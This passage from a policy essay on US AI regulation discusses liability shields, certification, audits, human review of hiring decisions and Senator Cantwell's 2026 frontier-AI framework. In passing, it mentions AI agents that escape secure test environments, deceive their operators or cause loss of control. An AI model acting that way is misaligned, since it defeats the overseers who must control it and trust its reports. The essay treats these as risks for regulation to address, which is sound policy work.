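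Guha and colleagues compared Wikipedia with the chatbots of 2023, so their result is a poor measure of what current models add, but regulators can still use their method of listing the steps towards a harm and looking for one that is scarce and easy to control. Breaking into a network doesn't require a laboratory or a germ sample, so the model may be the scarce step, and controlling it makes more sense than it does for biology. Attackers also need software with unrepaired flaws, so giving defenders early access to models can help. A compute threshold would be a poor way to regulate biased hiring tools, because a small statistical program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model.

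Guha and colleagues also describe conflicts between goals. A strict privacy rule might stop an employer from collecting applicants' race, but without that information nobody can measure whether its software treats racial groups differently. Lawmakers who want both privacy and fairness have to specify how employers may collect the data and who may see it.

They also ask whether anyone can carry out a rule. A requirement to explain every AI decision may fail because no reliable method exists, and an audit requirement may fail because no agency has the staff to supervise it. They recommend reporting harmful events and supervising private auditors better, and advise against creating a single new super-agency for AI. Their caution makes sense for requirements that nobody knows how to meet, but it is a weaker objection to reporting an escaped agent, which a developer can do as soon as it finds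 one.

### How instruments help or undermine each other

Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a way to make outside checks attractive to developers. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers, and each developer could choose whether to seek certification. A certified company would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models couldn't sue the company under tort law.

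Ball prefers competing certifiers, with safeguards against leniency, to a licence from one agency. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body and that such a body would hold too much power.

The liability shield could weaken the care that certification is meant to encourage. Suppose a certified developer could spend $100 million on monitoring and prevent $300 million of expected harm from misuse. If it had to pay for that harm, it would spend the money. With the shield, it would save $100 million by skipping the monitoring, unless its certifier required it. The certifier therefore has to know which precautions are worthwhile, but developers often know this better.

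Khan thinks liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties real consequences. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says developers must not be the only ones setting the safety standards that bind them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns that outside assessment could lead to capture and to "regulatory moats" that protect established companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

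Ball's plan has a reasonable defence. Victims of misuse already struggle to prove that a developer caused their injury, so some would lose little under its liability shield, and the public would gain checks that developers can otherwise refuse. The shield wouldn't have covered the July attack, because no customer misused anything, and it wouldn't affect civil-rights claims like Mobley's. A legislature could narrow it further by withdrawing protection from a developer that hid evidence from its certifier or ignored a known danger.

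Government approval can also block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred many state claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the FDA had approved. The federal law on medical devices had a clause overriding state requirements, but the one on drugs did not. A licensing law for AI should specify whether approval blocks lawsuits. Making approval a complete defence would give the developer little reason to fix a danger that officials missed, whereas treating it only as evidence of care would preserve a reason to look for such dangers.

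Human oversight can also weaken liability by letting a vendor argue that the employer is responsible. Workday, for example, argues that its software only evaluates applicants and that the employer decides. In 2024 Air Canada argued the opposite, telling a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this. Montgomery sees both arguments as ways for an institution to avoid responsibility, and describes reviewers who can approve a result but rarely change it as having "agency without authority". A law that requires human review should therefore keep the employer liable for the decision and allow the vendor to be held liable too.

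California's SB 947 requires human review of AI firing decisions but gives employees little power to enforce that duty. If an employer breaks the act, an employee can't sue for lost wages or emotional distress, according to National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions*. She can sue on the state's behalf for penalties, but she may not recover her lost pay even if she wins.

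Worker reports can make audits much better by showing auditors where to look. If an auditor reads 300 of 100,000 test records at random, any particular record has only a 0.3% chance of being read. An employee who remembers the test can tell the auditor which record to read. The auditor can then check her account, which protects the company from false accusations and makes true ones more credible. This works only if the law protects employees who speak to auditors.

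Audits in turn need someone who can act on their findings. Miranda Bogen, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology's work on AI governance, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Lawsuits are one such tool, but a developer that fears them may keep auditors away from its worst problems. Lawmakers could make auditors' access compulsory and reduce penalties for companies that promptly report and fix faults.

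The order in which rules take effect also matters. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require a federal evaluation before release and replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan points out that the evaluators couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect if the agency were understaffed. Evaluators also have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. If Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests existed, developers could spend years under neither. Settling definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

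### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026 that combines duties on developers with rights for people affected by AI. She could return as the committee's chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. The framework has six principles but no legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

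| Part | What Cantwell proposes |
|---|---|
| Standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, sets and updates safety standards |
| Audits | A covered model stays unreleased until an independent audit confirms that it meets them |
| Testing | Government and outside experts keep testing models |
| Reports | Developers disclose serious risks and promptly report incidents, including loss of control over agents |
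| Liability | Developers answer under civil and criminal law for foreseeable harm |
| Worker protection | Employees and contractors can report dangers without retaliation; the government funds training |
| Human oversight | People can challenge important decisions made with AI and get a timely review by a qualified person |

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes the standards and the audit before release. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) adds details on liability, whistleblowers and human review. According to MeriTalk, Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Soviet-era red phone.

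The framework covers both harms in Shavell's tests. A rejected job applicant could find out that AI had affected the decision and ask a qualified person to reconsider it. A bill should also require statistics by group that would reveal a pattern. For cyberattacks, the framework provides standards, tests and audits before release, and liability afterwards. It also divides the testing sensibly. A committee aide told Roll Call that questions about nuclear or biological weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better placed to study agents that deceive their operators.

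Cantwell's audit requirement would work much like a licence, since a model that failed couldn't be released, and it would leave the same gap before release. Her standards would address agents that escape secure test environments, so the final bill could apply some duties during development. Drafters would have to decide which of the almost weekly updates need a new audit.

For workers, the framework relies on training and protection for those who report problems. These measures could help an auditor find a hidden danger, but they give a warehouse worker far less power over a monitoring system than a German works council has.

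Enforcement is unsettled. The committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. Several senators from both parties have pushed to hold makers and users of advanced AI both civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Making users liable could encourage a hospital to supervise an agent properly, but it would be unfair if the fault lay in a model that the hospital couldn't inspect.

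The libertarian Cato Institute objects to the framework's treatment of state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaces the states' rules, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The objection is strong for an employer that hires in many states with different rules on AI. It is weaker for frontier developers, since California's and New York's laws are already so similar. In November, after the elections, Londono argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the need to avoid a presidential veto favours light rules that address core concerns.

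Congress may have to replace state laws to win Republican votes, but it can choose when to do so. It could leave California's and New York's laws in force until NIST has published its standards and there are enough qualified auditors to check compliance. Developers would eventually get the single set of rules that Cato wants, and they would have a reason to help finish it.
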